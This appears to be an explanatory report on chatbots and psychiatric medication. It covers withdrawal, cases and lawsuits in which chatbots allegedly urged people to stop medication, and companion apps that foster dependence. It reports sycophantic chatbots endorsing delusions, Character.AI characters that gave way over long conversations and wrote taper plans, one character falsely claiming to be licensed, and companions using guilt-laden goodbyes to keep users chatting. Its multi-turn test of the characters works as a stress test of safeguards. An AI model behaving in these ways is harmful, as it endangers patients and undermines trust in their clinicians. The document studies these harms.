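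Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. The lower figures estimate how many people have symptoms caused by stopping the drug, mostly after short treatment. The 55% figure includes everyone with any symptom, and it too comes mainly from short-term users. ANTLER adds evidence on long-term use, since most of its patients had taken antidepressants for years. At twelve weeks, those assigned to stop averaged 3.1 new or worse symptoms from a list of 15, compared with 1.3 among those who continued. Withdrawal after long use therefore seems real and fairly common, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often it is severe.

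### Withdrawal from benzodiazepines

Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam and clonazepam, relieve anxiety quickly. *Supporting Patients Through Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Zgierska, Boyle and Conigliaro, 2025) reports that guidelines generally advise against using them for more than four weeks, but that long-term use is common. The body adapts to regular use, so stopping suddenly can cause severe anxiety, insomnia and life-threatening seizures.

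This physical dependence differs from addiction, which also involves craving and compulsive use. *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction* cites an estimate that 98% of people who take benzodiazepines do not have a use disorder. Someone who has followed their prescription for years may be frightened or ashamed to hear that they are "addicted" and stop at once, which is the most dangerous response. A joint guideline from ten American medical and professional societies covers tapering, but most of it rests on clinical consensus because there are few trials, as Blazes, Leung and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward clarifying ASAM's inpatient and residential benzodiazepine tapering recommendations*.

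### A fair answer to "should I stop?"

The answer depends on the drug, the illness and the reason for asking. Suppose a man had one episode of depression five years ago, has been well since, and asks about stopping sertraline. He deserves to hear that many people stop without relapsing, but that stopping leads to roughly 18 more relapses per 100 people over a year, and that withdrawal can feel like the illness coming back. He could be unprepared if he is told that withdrawal is always mild, or stay on a drug he no longer needs if he hears only about the worst cases. His doctor can plan the taper and check on him afterwards.

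A woman with bipolar disorder who wants to stop lithium tonight because she has never felt better should contact her prescriber that day, before she changes anything, because feeling that well may be an early sign of mania. If she wants to stop because lithium gives her a tremor, the prescriber may be able to treat it without stopping the drug.

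## How chatbots discourage medication and therapy

A chatbot can tell someone outright to stop their medication, or lead them to that decision by agreeing with a doubt they already had or making their next appointment seem unnecessary. A safeguard that catches explicit instructions may miss this indirect encouragement.

### How a reply can lead someone to stop

A chatbot's discouragement of medication is easiest to recognise when it gives a direct instruction, such as "skip tonight's dose". It can also discourage medication by agreeing with a decision the user has already made, which looks milder. If a man writes that he has thrown away his lithium and the chatbot praises him for taking charge of his health, the praise may keep him from asking for a new prescription the next morning.

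A chatbot can also dispute the diagnosis. This undermines the whole treatment, because someone who comes to believe they never had bipolar disorder sees no reason to put up with lithium's side effects, see a psychiatrist or watch for early signs of mania. In terms of the framework tested by Horne and colleagues, they no longer believe they need the drug.

A chatbot's plan for tapering a drug can make users feel supervised as they stop taking it, even though the chatbot has no blood results, can't see whether they have stopped sleeping, and probably won't check on them two weeks later.

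Some people may keep taking their tablets but stop going to appointments because a chatbot answers their questions. Nobody then checks their blood or notices that the drug no longer suits them. Therapy is even easier to replace, since the chatbot can seem to be doing the same job. A chatbot can also turn a patient against a therapist. If a woman with OCD complains that her therapist asked her to touch a bin and not wash her hands, a chatbot might reply, "A good therapist would never make you feel unsafe." This would steer her away from the discomfort that exposure therapy depends on, even though it sounds protective.

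Finally, a chatbot can get the facts wrong. Someone who reads that an antidepressant should work within days may decide after a week that it has failed. A chatbot can also mislead people by not asking them questions. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) reports that South Korea's consumer agency inspected four AI services and found that ChatGPT and Perplexity gave medical information based only on symptoms, without checking the user's age, other illnesses or current medication. A user who asked about restlessness and poor sleep could get advice about stress when the cause was a new antidepressant or the start of mania.

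### A chatbot called Noah

The best clinical evidence that a chatbot can contribute to non-adherence comes from one patient. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who had previously seen a school counsellor for social anxiety. He became withdrawn, began to behave oddly, and entered a programme for people with a first episode of psychosis. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission", and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors prescribed daily paliperidone, an antipsychotic, which he took with his parents' support.

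After six weeks his symptoms had improved only slightly. His parents said he had become more secretive. He used to spend a few hours on games and social media but now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. A doctor who knew only about the symptoms could easily have concluded that paliperidone did not work for him.

A peer-support worker who had gained the man's trust learned that he called the chatbot Noah and felt that nobody else understood him. The worker also learned that when the man told the chatbot he was worried about taking paliperidone, it repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

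The team switched him to a long-acting injection of the same drug, given monthly after two starting doses, with his and his parents' agreement. They presented it as a way to avoid deciding about treatment every day, and he accepted it on that basis.

Rather than argue with him about whether Noah was right, the team asked about his relationship with the chatbot and told him they were concerned that its advice had put his health at risk. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic language models, not conscious clinicians, and can unintentionally reinforce unsafe beliefs. They also wrote a safety plan with him, under which he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for brief, supervised tasks. His main support would come from an in-person group for people with social anxiety.

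Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions. He attended more groups, used the chatbot less and said he was disappointed that it had misled him about his medication. His stability closely followed how reliably he received the injections.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the chatbot a likely contributor to the treatment failure, but acknowledge that poor insight could also have led the patient to miss doses. He may have distrusted chemicals before he mentioned them to Noah. The injection, teaching sessions, safety plan and support group overlapped, so it is also unclear what helped him recover. The injection alone would probably have helped someone who had been skipping tablets.

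In other illnesses, as in this case, a drug can seem to have failed when the patient is not taking it. The remedy is harder to apply to those illnesses. Some people with bipolar disorder can take an antipsychotic by long-acting injection, but lithium and sertraline are not available in that form, so most people with depression or anxiety still have to decide each day whether to take a tablet.

### Characters that changed their advice

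Two American consumer groups tested how chatbots respond when a user keeps returning to the idea of stopping an antidepressant. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes conversations with five characters on Character.AI, a companion platform where users create characters for others to talk to. Four characters were therapists and one was a psychiatrist. They are companion chatbots playing a role, so the results do not apply to therapy chatbots such as Woebot.

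One researcher held all five conversations, each about 100 to 200 messages long. She played an adult with anxiety and depression who felt dazed and emotionally flat. The fictional patient's psychiatrist had recently switched them from Lexapro to Prozac, and they were unhappy with both the drug and the psychiatrist.

The most popular therapist character, with 7.3 million interactions on the platform, responded sensibly at first. When the tester suggested stopping her medication, at message 48, it asked about side effects and whether her doctor knew the medication wasn't helping. When she raised the idea again 15 messages later, it praised her honesty and said she was craving her own life, "raw and unfiltered". She then asked directly whether stopping was a good idea, and it warned her about withdrawal and recommended a slow taper under a doctor's guidance.

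About 30 messages later, the character gave her its own taper plan. Soon afterwards she asked whether she was making the right decision. She had asked nearly the same question 40 messages earlier and received a warning, but this time the character answered "Yes". When she said her psychiatrist thought Prozac was good for her, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

In STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Ellen Hengesbach writes that by then she had begun to express reservations about stopping. The character defended the plan instead of using her hesitation to send her back to her doctor.

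The psychiatrist character resisted for longer. It warned that stopping suddenly could bring the depression back and later asked whether the tester was romanticising her life before medication. But after about 150 messages it offered to discuss tapering without telling her to speak to her psychiatrist first, and it too gave her a plan. It eventually told her that coming off Prozac was worth the risks.

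The other three characters did not provide taper plans, but all five used sycophantic language. One therapist character agreed that Prozac seemed to be doing more harm than good. Another told the tester that she knew her own mind better than "anyone with a clipboard". Even without advice on doses, remarks like these could weaken a patient's trust in their doctor.

Some of the characters also presented themselves as clinicians. One falsely claimed to be licensed, although Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice. A notice that the character was not a licensed professional disappeared once the conversation started, but a second notice, to treat everything as fiction, stayed on the screen.

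Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens. The tester worked from a list of complaints, kept returning to them and did not repeat the conversations to see whether the results varied. Hengesbach does not claim that her experience is typical. Even so, real patients who want to stop a drug may also raise the subject several times. Both characters that later wrote taper plans would have passed a test that examined only their first reply about stopping.

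OpenAI has the same problem as Character.AI. Hengesbach and Winters quote its August 2025 statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". Their test cannot show how ChatGPT would have answered the same patient, or how any chatbot would have answered someone who wanted to stop lithium.

### When the doctor isn't listening

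The fictional patient had a reasonable complaint. A real man might tell a chatbot that his antidepressant has left him numb and unable to sleep, and that his doctor has twice told him to give it time. If the chatbot only repeats "talk to your doctor", it sends him back to someone who has already dismissed him.

Many patients get too little help deciding whether to stop their medication. In *Patients' Perspectives on Antidepressant Discontinuation and the Pharmacists' Role*, people who took antidepressants said their doctors seldom checked whether the drug was still working, and that nobody had told them at the start about coming off it. Doctors can also make stopping unsafe. Several people quoted in *I Wish It Were More Often Told to People*, an analysis of survey comments, had experienced or seen psychiatric medication stopped abruptly, in most cases reportedly by the prescriber. One wrote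 that a prescription had cut their dose to zero within a week.

A chatbot can help someone plan a medication taper. The blog post *Debugging my doctor* describes how its writer used ChatGPT to draw up a slow taper, due to take eight months, and took it to a doctor, who agreed to prescribe it. Another clinician, who knew more about tapering, later thought the plan made sense. This is one person's account, and people whose plans went badly may be less likely to write about them. Still, the doctor could have rejected the plan, and the writer could not have followed it without a prescription and a specialist pharmacy.

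The chatbot can accept the man's account of his side effects, help him list when they began and how they affect his work, and draft a message asking for a review. It can explain that doctors often change a dose or a drug because of side effects, and that he can ask for a second opinion. It could also suggest talking to a pharmacist. Some patients in *Patients' Perspectives* preferred pharmacists because they were knowledgeable and easy to reach. But the chatbot should not declare his doctor wrong after hearing only his side, or give him a personal schedule to follow alone.

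In the Character.AI test, the psychiatrist character briefly responded appropriately before changing its position. It offered to help the tester plan a conversation with her psychiatrist or find a clinician who "listens first and prescribes second".

If a chatbot refuses to write a plan for a man who has decided to stop his medication, he may stop overnight, which is often more dangerous than stopping gradually. The chatbot can warn him about that and help him reach a pharmacist or another prescriber the same day without writing the schedule itself. A plan based on his account alone could miss another drug he takes, or an earlier manic episode he did not think to mention.

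A chatbot that always advised people to keep taking a drug until their next appointment would also be unsafe. Vomiting, confusion and a coarse tremor in someone who takes lithium can be signs of poisoning, and a new rash in someone who takes lamotrigine can be the start of a dangerous reaction. Both need urgent medical advice, which a chatbot could delay if it treated every worry about medication as a lack of commitment.

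### Press reports and a complaint to the regulator

Journalists have reported several cases in which ChatGPT allegedly told people to stop their medication. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, became convinced that he was living in a simulation after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. The New York Times, which published his story in June 2025, reported that ChatGPT had instructed him to give up his anxiety medication and sleeping pills (Al-Sibai, *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*). According to Longreads (2025), which published an extract from the story, he did so and cut himself off from friends and family after the chatbot advised "minimal interaction" with people. He later questioned ChatGPT further and the delusion lifted.

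Torres followed a chatbot's direct instruction about his anxiety medication. But he was delusional at the time, so his case is weak evidence of how someone with an anxiety disorder and no psychosis would respond to the same advice.

The complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, is weaker evidence. In March 2025 a woman told the agency that her son had had a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts hers among seven complaints to the agency that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. Anyone can file a complaint, and a complaint does not establish that the events happened as described. This account comes from the man's mother, not from him or his doctor.

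Al-Sibai also reports on a woman who had managed her schizophrenia with medication for years. Her sister told the magazine Futurism that the woman now called ChatGPT her best friend, that it had confirmed she did not have schizophrenia, and that she had stopped her medication. The woman also reportedly used it to confirm harms from her drugs, including side effects she did not have. If this is accurate, the chatbot made her feel less need for treatment and worry more about it. The sister's account cannot show whether the woman already doubted her diagnosis, or whether a relapse had begun before she used ChatGPT.

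Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, called this kind of outcome the "greatest danger" he could imagine the technology posing to someone with a mental illness. OpenAI responded that it had built safeguards to make ChatGPT less likely to reinforce harmful ideas and was still working on how the chatbot handles sensitive situations. Futurism said it had also heard of people with bipolar disorder who stopped their medication because AI told them to, but it did not give enough detail to assess those cases.

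In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over her death, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT helped her taper lamotrigine, which she took for severe epilepsy, and misled her about the danger. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Doctors told the journalist that the taper was unsafe and could have triggered seizures. Wan was lonely, had lost her job, and had sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025.

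EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to Wan's death. Her risk from stopping also differed from that of someone who takes lamotrigine for bipolar disorder and has never had a seizure. But the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave a real patient the same kind of help that the Character.AI characters gave.

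Several of the best cases concern psychosis rather than ordinary depression or anxiety. Noah's user, the woman with schizophrenia, and the man described by Shah and Morrin, who refused olanzapine partly on a chatbot's advice, all had psychotic illnesses. Psychosis reduces insight, so these patients may have been less able to recognise bad advice and more likely to stop treatment even without encouragement. Someone with depression can usually question what a chatbot tells them, but hopelessness might make "this drug will never help you" easy to believe. There is much less evidence for this.

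When someone relapses after using a chatbot, the timing alone does not show what part the chatbot played. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman whose psychosis returned after she had stopped her antipsychotic and kept using a chatbot. The paper's summary of the case does not say that the chatbot advised her to stop. She could have relapsed because she was no longer taking the drug, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

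### How many people change their medication

Surveys suggest that many people act on chatbot advice about medicines. The Korea Consumer Agency surveyed adults who had used AI when buying or taking medicines or supplements. SingleCare, a prescription discount company, asked in 2026 whether AI had changed how people took their medication. Gallup asked Americans who had recently used AI for health advice whether they had skipped seeing a provider because of it. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information.

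| Survey | Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Consumer Agency, via The Korea Daily | 500 adults who used AI to buy or take medicines or supplements | Stopped or changed a prescription drug without asking a professional | 22% |
| SingleCare | All respondents | Changed how they took medication because of AI information | 49% |
| SingleCare | Those who used AI to guide how they took medication | Stopped a medication | 16% |
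| Gallup | People who used AI for health advice in the past 30 days | Skipped a visit to a provider | 14% |
| Yun and Bickmore | 63 people who used chatbots for health information | Followed the advice | 48% |

None of these figures is specific to psychiatric drugs. There is no usable estimate of how many people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder have stopped treatment because of a chatbot.

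The Korean figure is the most relevant because it covers changes made without professional advice. Of the 110 people who made such a change, 56 reported ill effects. The most common were mild, such as heartburn and indigestion, although The Korea Daily described the effects as serious in its headline. About 19% of the 110 had a setback in their treatment, and 14.5% needed further treatment for a severe reaction. The survey excluded people who had never used AI for medicines, so it can't be used to estimate how many Korean adults have made such a change.

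SingleCare's 49% figure includes people who took a tablet at a different time of day or started a new drug, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. Some of the changes reported in these surveys may have been sensible. Others might have happened without a chatbot, since about half of people with depression or bipolar disorder don't take their medication as prescribed. A better survey would record which drug the person stopped, whether they had decided to stop before consulting the chatbot, and what happened afterwards.

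Other findings are more reassuring. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people were less likely to follow advice from chatbots than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. But they were also less likely to check the chatbots' advice, and the survey included only 63 people. PBS reports that about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about three in ten who had used AI, so most people have evidently not replaced their doctors. These figures cover health in general, though, and someone can see a doctor about a physical problem while avoiding their psychiatrist.

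### Helping people keep taking medication

Chatbots could also support adherence. Abesadze and colleagues cite evidence that conversational agents can improve access to health information, encourage changes in behaviour and keep patients engaged with their care. This is promising, but patients who use an app regularly can still miss doses of their medication.

The right help depends on why a person misses doses. A nightly reminder could be enough for someone who forgets, but it would probably irritate a woman who has decided that she no longer needs lithium. She might benefit more from a chatbot that asked what had changed, explained why people take lithium when they feel well, and helped her tell her psychiatrist about her tremor. A trial of such a chatbot should measure adherence with blood tests or pharmacy records as well as patients' own reports, and should check whether mood episodes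 became less frequent. It should also count people who stopped on their own separately from those whose doctors agreed that they should stop, because stopping with a doctor's agreement is not a failure of the chatbot.

### How clinicians can find out

A clinician may see only that a drug is not working. A low lithium level can suggest that a patient has missed doses, but not why. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas recommend asking about chatbots when a young person with psychosis spends a lot of time online and seems not to respond to early treatment. Their brief screen covers hours of daily use, secrecy about the conversations and reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

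The AWARE framework by Hudon and colleagues is a fuller set of questions for clinicians. The name stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. The clinician asks patients which chatbots they use and how often, what needs the chatbots meet, and how they would describe their relationship with the chatbots. The clinician also asks whether the chatbots have influenced the patient's beliefs, safety or important decisions, and how they have affected the patient's sleep, work, relationships and treatment.

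The most direct question about non-adherence is, "What role, if any, has AI played in decisions about your treatment or medications?" Asking whether AI has influenced decisions about seeking professional help could reveal that a patient has given up therapy without saying so. Asking how the patient decides when to trust AI and when to trust other people might show whose advice they would follow if the chatbot and the psychiatrist disagreed.

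The wording is neutral because a question like "Has ChatGPT been telling you to stop your tablets?" encourages a quick no, especially from someone who expects a lecture. An open question also lets the patient say that a chatbot persuaded them to continue their medication or helped them prepare for the appointment.

Hudon and colleagues advise clinicians to record more than "uses ChatGPT". Their sample note describes a patient who uses the chatbot for one to two hours a day for emotional support and problem solving, feels understood by it, and reports no AI-related changes in treatment decisions. If the same patient later reports five hours a day and missed doses, the next clinician can compare that with the earlier note and see the change.

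AWARE is a conversation guide, not a validated test. Its developers based it on the literature and their clinical judgement, and they say research still needs to establish whether it covers the right subjects and improves assessments. They do not expect clinicians to ask every patient every question. If an answer raises concern, the clinician should assess the risk in the usual way instead of relying on the framework.

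The questions also work only if the patient is willing to answer them. Noah's user was guarded with clinicians and confided in a peer-support worker, and most of the Belgian therapy patients surveyed by Bernaerts and colleagues had not told their therapists about their chatbot use. If the patient agrees, a clinician could read the relevant exchange with them. The exchange might show whether the chatbot suggested stopping, supported a decision the patient had already made, or gave a warning that the patient ignored. If the patient had complained about side effects for weeks before the chatbot criticized the drug, the clinician should start with the side effects.

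## Emotional dependence on a companion

The young man who called his chatbot Noah felt that nobody else understood him, which may be why he took its advice about medication so seriously. People without psychosis can also rely this heavily on a chatbot, and the reliance can harm them even if the chatbot never gives bad advice.

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or decisions, find it hard to cut back, and get less support elsewhere because of it. People can use a chatbot often or be attached to it without being dependent. A student who spends three hours a day asking ChatGPT about organic chemistry will probably stop after the exam. A widower may look forward to talking to his Replika every evening, and would miss it, but still have lunch with his daughter on Sundays. He has become dependent if he starts cancelling lunch to talk to it and can't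 get through an evening without it.

Addiction is a clinical term, and neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists an addiction to chatbots. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) warn that applying drug addiction criteria to chatbot use can make ordinary use look like an illness.

### What the questionnaires measure

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used two questionnaires. One adapts the "craving" items from a scale of dependence on another person to measure distress when apart from a chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The other, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. A newer scale, described in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), also covers fear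 of losing the emotional connection with the AI.

These questionnaires can miss people who consider themselves dependent. Milton's team surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing measures. They described constant use, saving effort and handing tasks to chatbots, and some felt their abilities were fading. Most did not say they used chatbots to manage their feelings, so a low score for craving may have been accurate. But someone with anxiety who can't book a train without consulting ChatGPT could also score low, because they feel no affection for it.

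Questions about separation can also be hard to answer, because a person whose companion is always on their phone may never have spent a day without it. A high score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the person gave up friends for the chatbot or had already lost touch with them while depressed.

### Why some people are at higher risk

People can ask a chatbot for reassurance repeatedly without annoying it, which also appeals to people with depression who feel like a burden and people with social anxiety who fear disapproval. A partner's four-hour silence can feel like the end of the relationship to someone who fears abandonment, whereas an AI companion replies in seconds and doesn't leave them for someone else.

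A companion chatbot also requires very little of its user in return. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares chatbots with what psychologists know about close relationships. It concludes that chatbots can make people feel supported, but that users miss out on the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. This could matter a great deal in depression, because doing something tiring for a friend, such as driving them to hospital, is evidence against the belief that one is useless.

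*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chatbot may ask for attention and emotional support, and that users can feel stressed when they can't provide it. It also reports that some people in long-term relationships with chatbots experience psychological dependence and withdrawal.

The evidence on who becomes dependent is mostly correlational. Milton and colleagues cite a study in which loneliness and social anxiety were the main predictors of problematic use, and the study of Chinese adolescents mentioned earlier found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent at the end, and participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier. This tendency is the closest measure in this research to fear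 of abandonment, which is a narrower trait.

### Features that deepen reliance

Developers can make a chatbot seem more human by giving it a name and an informal style, or by slowing its replies as though someone were typing. In real chat logs, chatbots have also declared love and claimed to be sentient. Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer.

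The best-documented feature is that some companions pressure users to stay when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The study checked 200 replies from each app for attempts to make the user stay. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Others hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user's arm.

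Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, so a companion doesn't need these tactics to function. It is unclear from the audit whether the companies intended them. On several apps the researchers picked popular characters, and a language model playing a possessive boyfriend may plead without any instruction to keep users online.

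De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one, after which they were free to leave at once. Those who received a neutral reply stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. With the reply "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," the averages were 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times as much engagement is therefore relative to a very low baseline.

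Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were polite. One told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too." Guilt had no measurable effect, but these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to it every night for a year and is terrified of hurting or losing people might react quite differently.

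In a final experiment, people who read a needy or coercive goodbye said they would be more likely to stop using the app. The hint about "one more thing" did not have this effect, although it had kept people on the app longest. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep using the hint and drop the needy and coercive goodbyes.

### Wanting a companion and liking it

Addiction researchers distinguish between wanting something and liking it. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year but crave them as much as ever. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar split in people who talked to a chatbot (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

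Researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version and to either emotional topics or British politics.

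At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People with a warm version were also about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and typical models released in 2025 were not far below that level of warmth. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

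Kirk and colleagues also tracked each participant's ratings over the month. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, a pattern they call a dependency profile. It was about four percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones, or one additional case for every 23 people, so most of those who showed it would probably have done so even with a cold version. The difference rose to one additional case for every 11 people when a warm version that discussed emotional topics was compared with a cold one that discussed politics. These are early signs from a few weeks of ratings and don't amount to a diagnosis.

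A month of warm conversation with an AI did not improve depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the emotional conversations did not help, while the political ones helped a little.

### Loneliness and dependence in other trials

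Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end of the study, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. The differences were small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer.

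Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, so confiding in a chatbot may not be what makes people depend on it. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study.

A later trial did include people who used no chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), first-semester university students spent two weeks texting another student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood after a conversation,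 so a person could reasonably feel it was helping while their loneliness stayed the same. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial that compared a companion with word games for 21 days.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person than the one-day group. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have typed into ChatGPT. Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result applies more to everyday assistants than to companions.

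| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Text or voice; type of conversation | Fell slightly overall; higher in heavy users | Higher in heavy users |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No effect of warmth | More sadness at parting with a warm chatbot |
| UBC | 296 students, 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Fell only with a fellow student | Students kept up texting with a person more than with the chatbot |
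| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 people, 3 weeks | Companion or word games | No overall effect | Word games more habit-forming |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Slightly lower after two weeks without | No clear difference in problematic use two weeks later |

None of the main results is broken down by diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues measured symptoms of depression and anxiety as outcomes for the whole group, so an average effect close to zero could hide harm or benefit to a small number of people with severe depression.

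Four weeks is also a short time to study a relationship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing. People who were still heavily involved a year later reported lower wellbeing, a link explained mainly by spending less time with others in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so some users may have become depressed first, then withdrawn from friends and turned to the app.

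### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can hurt dependent users by changing its chatbot, even if the chatbot writes nothing harmful. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. Users who regarded their Replika as a partner were suddenly rebuffed by it. De Freitas and colleagues describe these users' reactions as similar to grief. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

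The same thing happened with a general-purpose chatbot. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. GPT-4o was also the model behind many of the reported cases of harmful agreement. Keeping it available would have prolonged that risk, but removing it took away something that some people relied on every day.

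Suddenly losing a chatbot could be especially hard for someone with depression who speaks to nobody else, or for someone who already expects to be abandoned. Friends may not recognise it as a loss. The trials offer only limited reassurance. In Kirk and colleagues' study, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye to it. Few felt worse afterwards, except among those who had been given the coldest version. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI for two weeks did not affect mood. But the participants had agreed to the ending in advance, and few are likely to have depended on a chatbot for company.

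### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit is the best-known claim that dependence on a companion led to a death. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida.

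She alleged that the company designed its characters to seem like real people and to keep children talking. According to her complaint, Sewell became dependent on the app, withdrew from his family and lost interest in school and basketball. She also alleged that characters engaged him in sexual role-play and that the app did not get him help when he wrote about suicide. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder in the months before he died.

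Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of them to proceed and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court they had agreed to settle, as did several other families with similar cases. They did not disclose the terms. No jury will decide whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, and the settlement is not evidence that it did. His diagnosis doesn't answer that question either, since he could have turned to the app because he was already unwell and then become worse because of it.

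### People with nobody else to talk to

Some research finds that AI companions relieve loneliness. In earlier studies by De Freitas and colleagues, one of which involved 15 minutes of conversation a day for a week, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, largely because they felt heard. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 students (3%) credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. Respondents had chosen to use the app and there was no comparison group, but it would be wrong to dismiss these accounts.

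The results may differ because the studies lasted for different lengths of time and compared the chatbot with different alternatives. A companion can improve someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. It may also do worse than a fellow student but better than nothing. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the student trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more valuable to isolated groups such as elderly adults.

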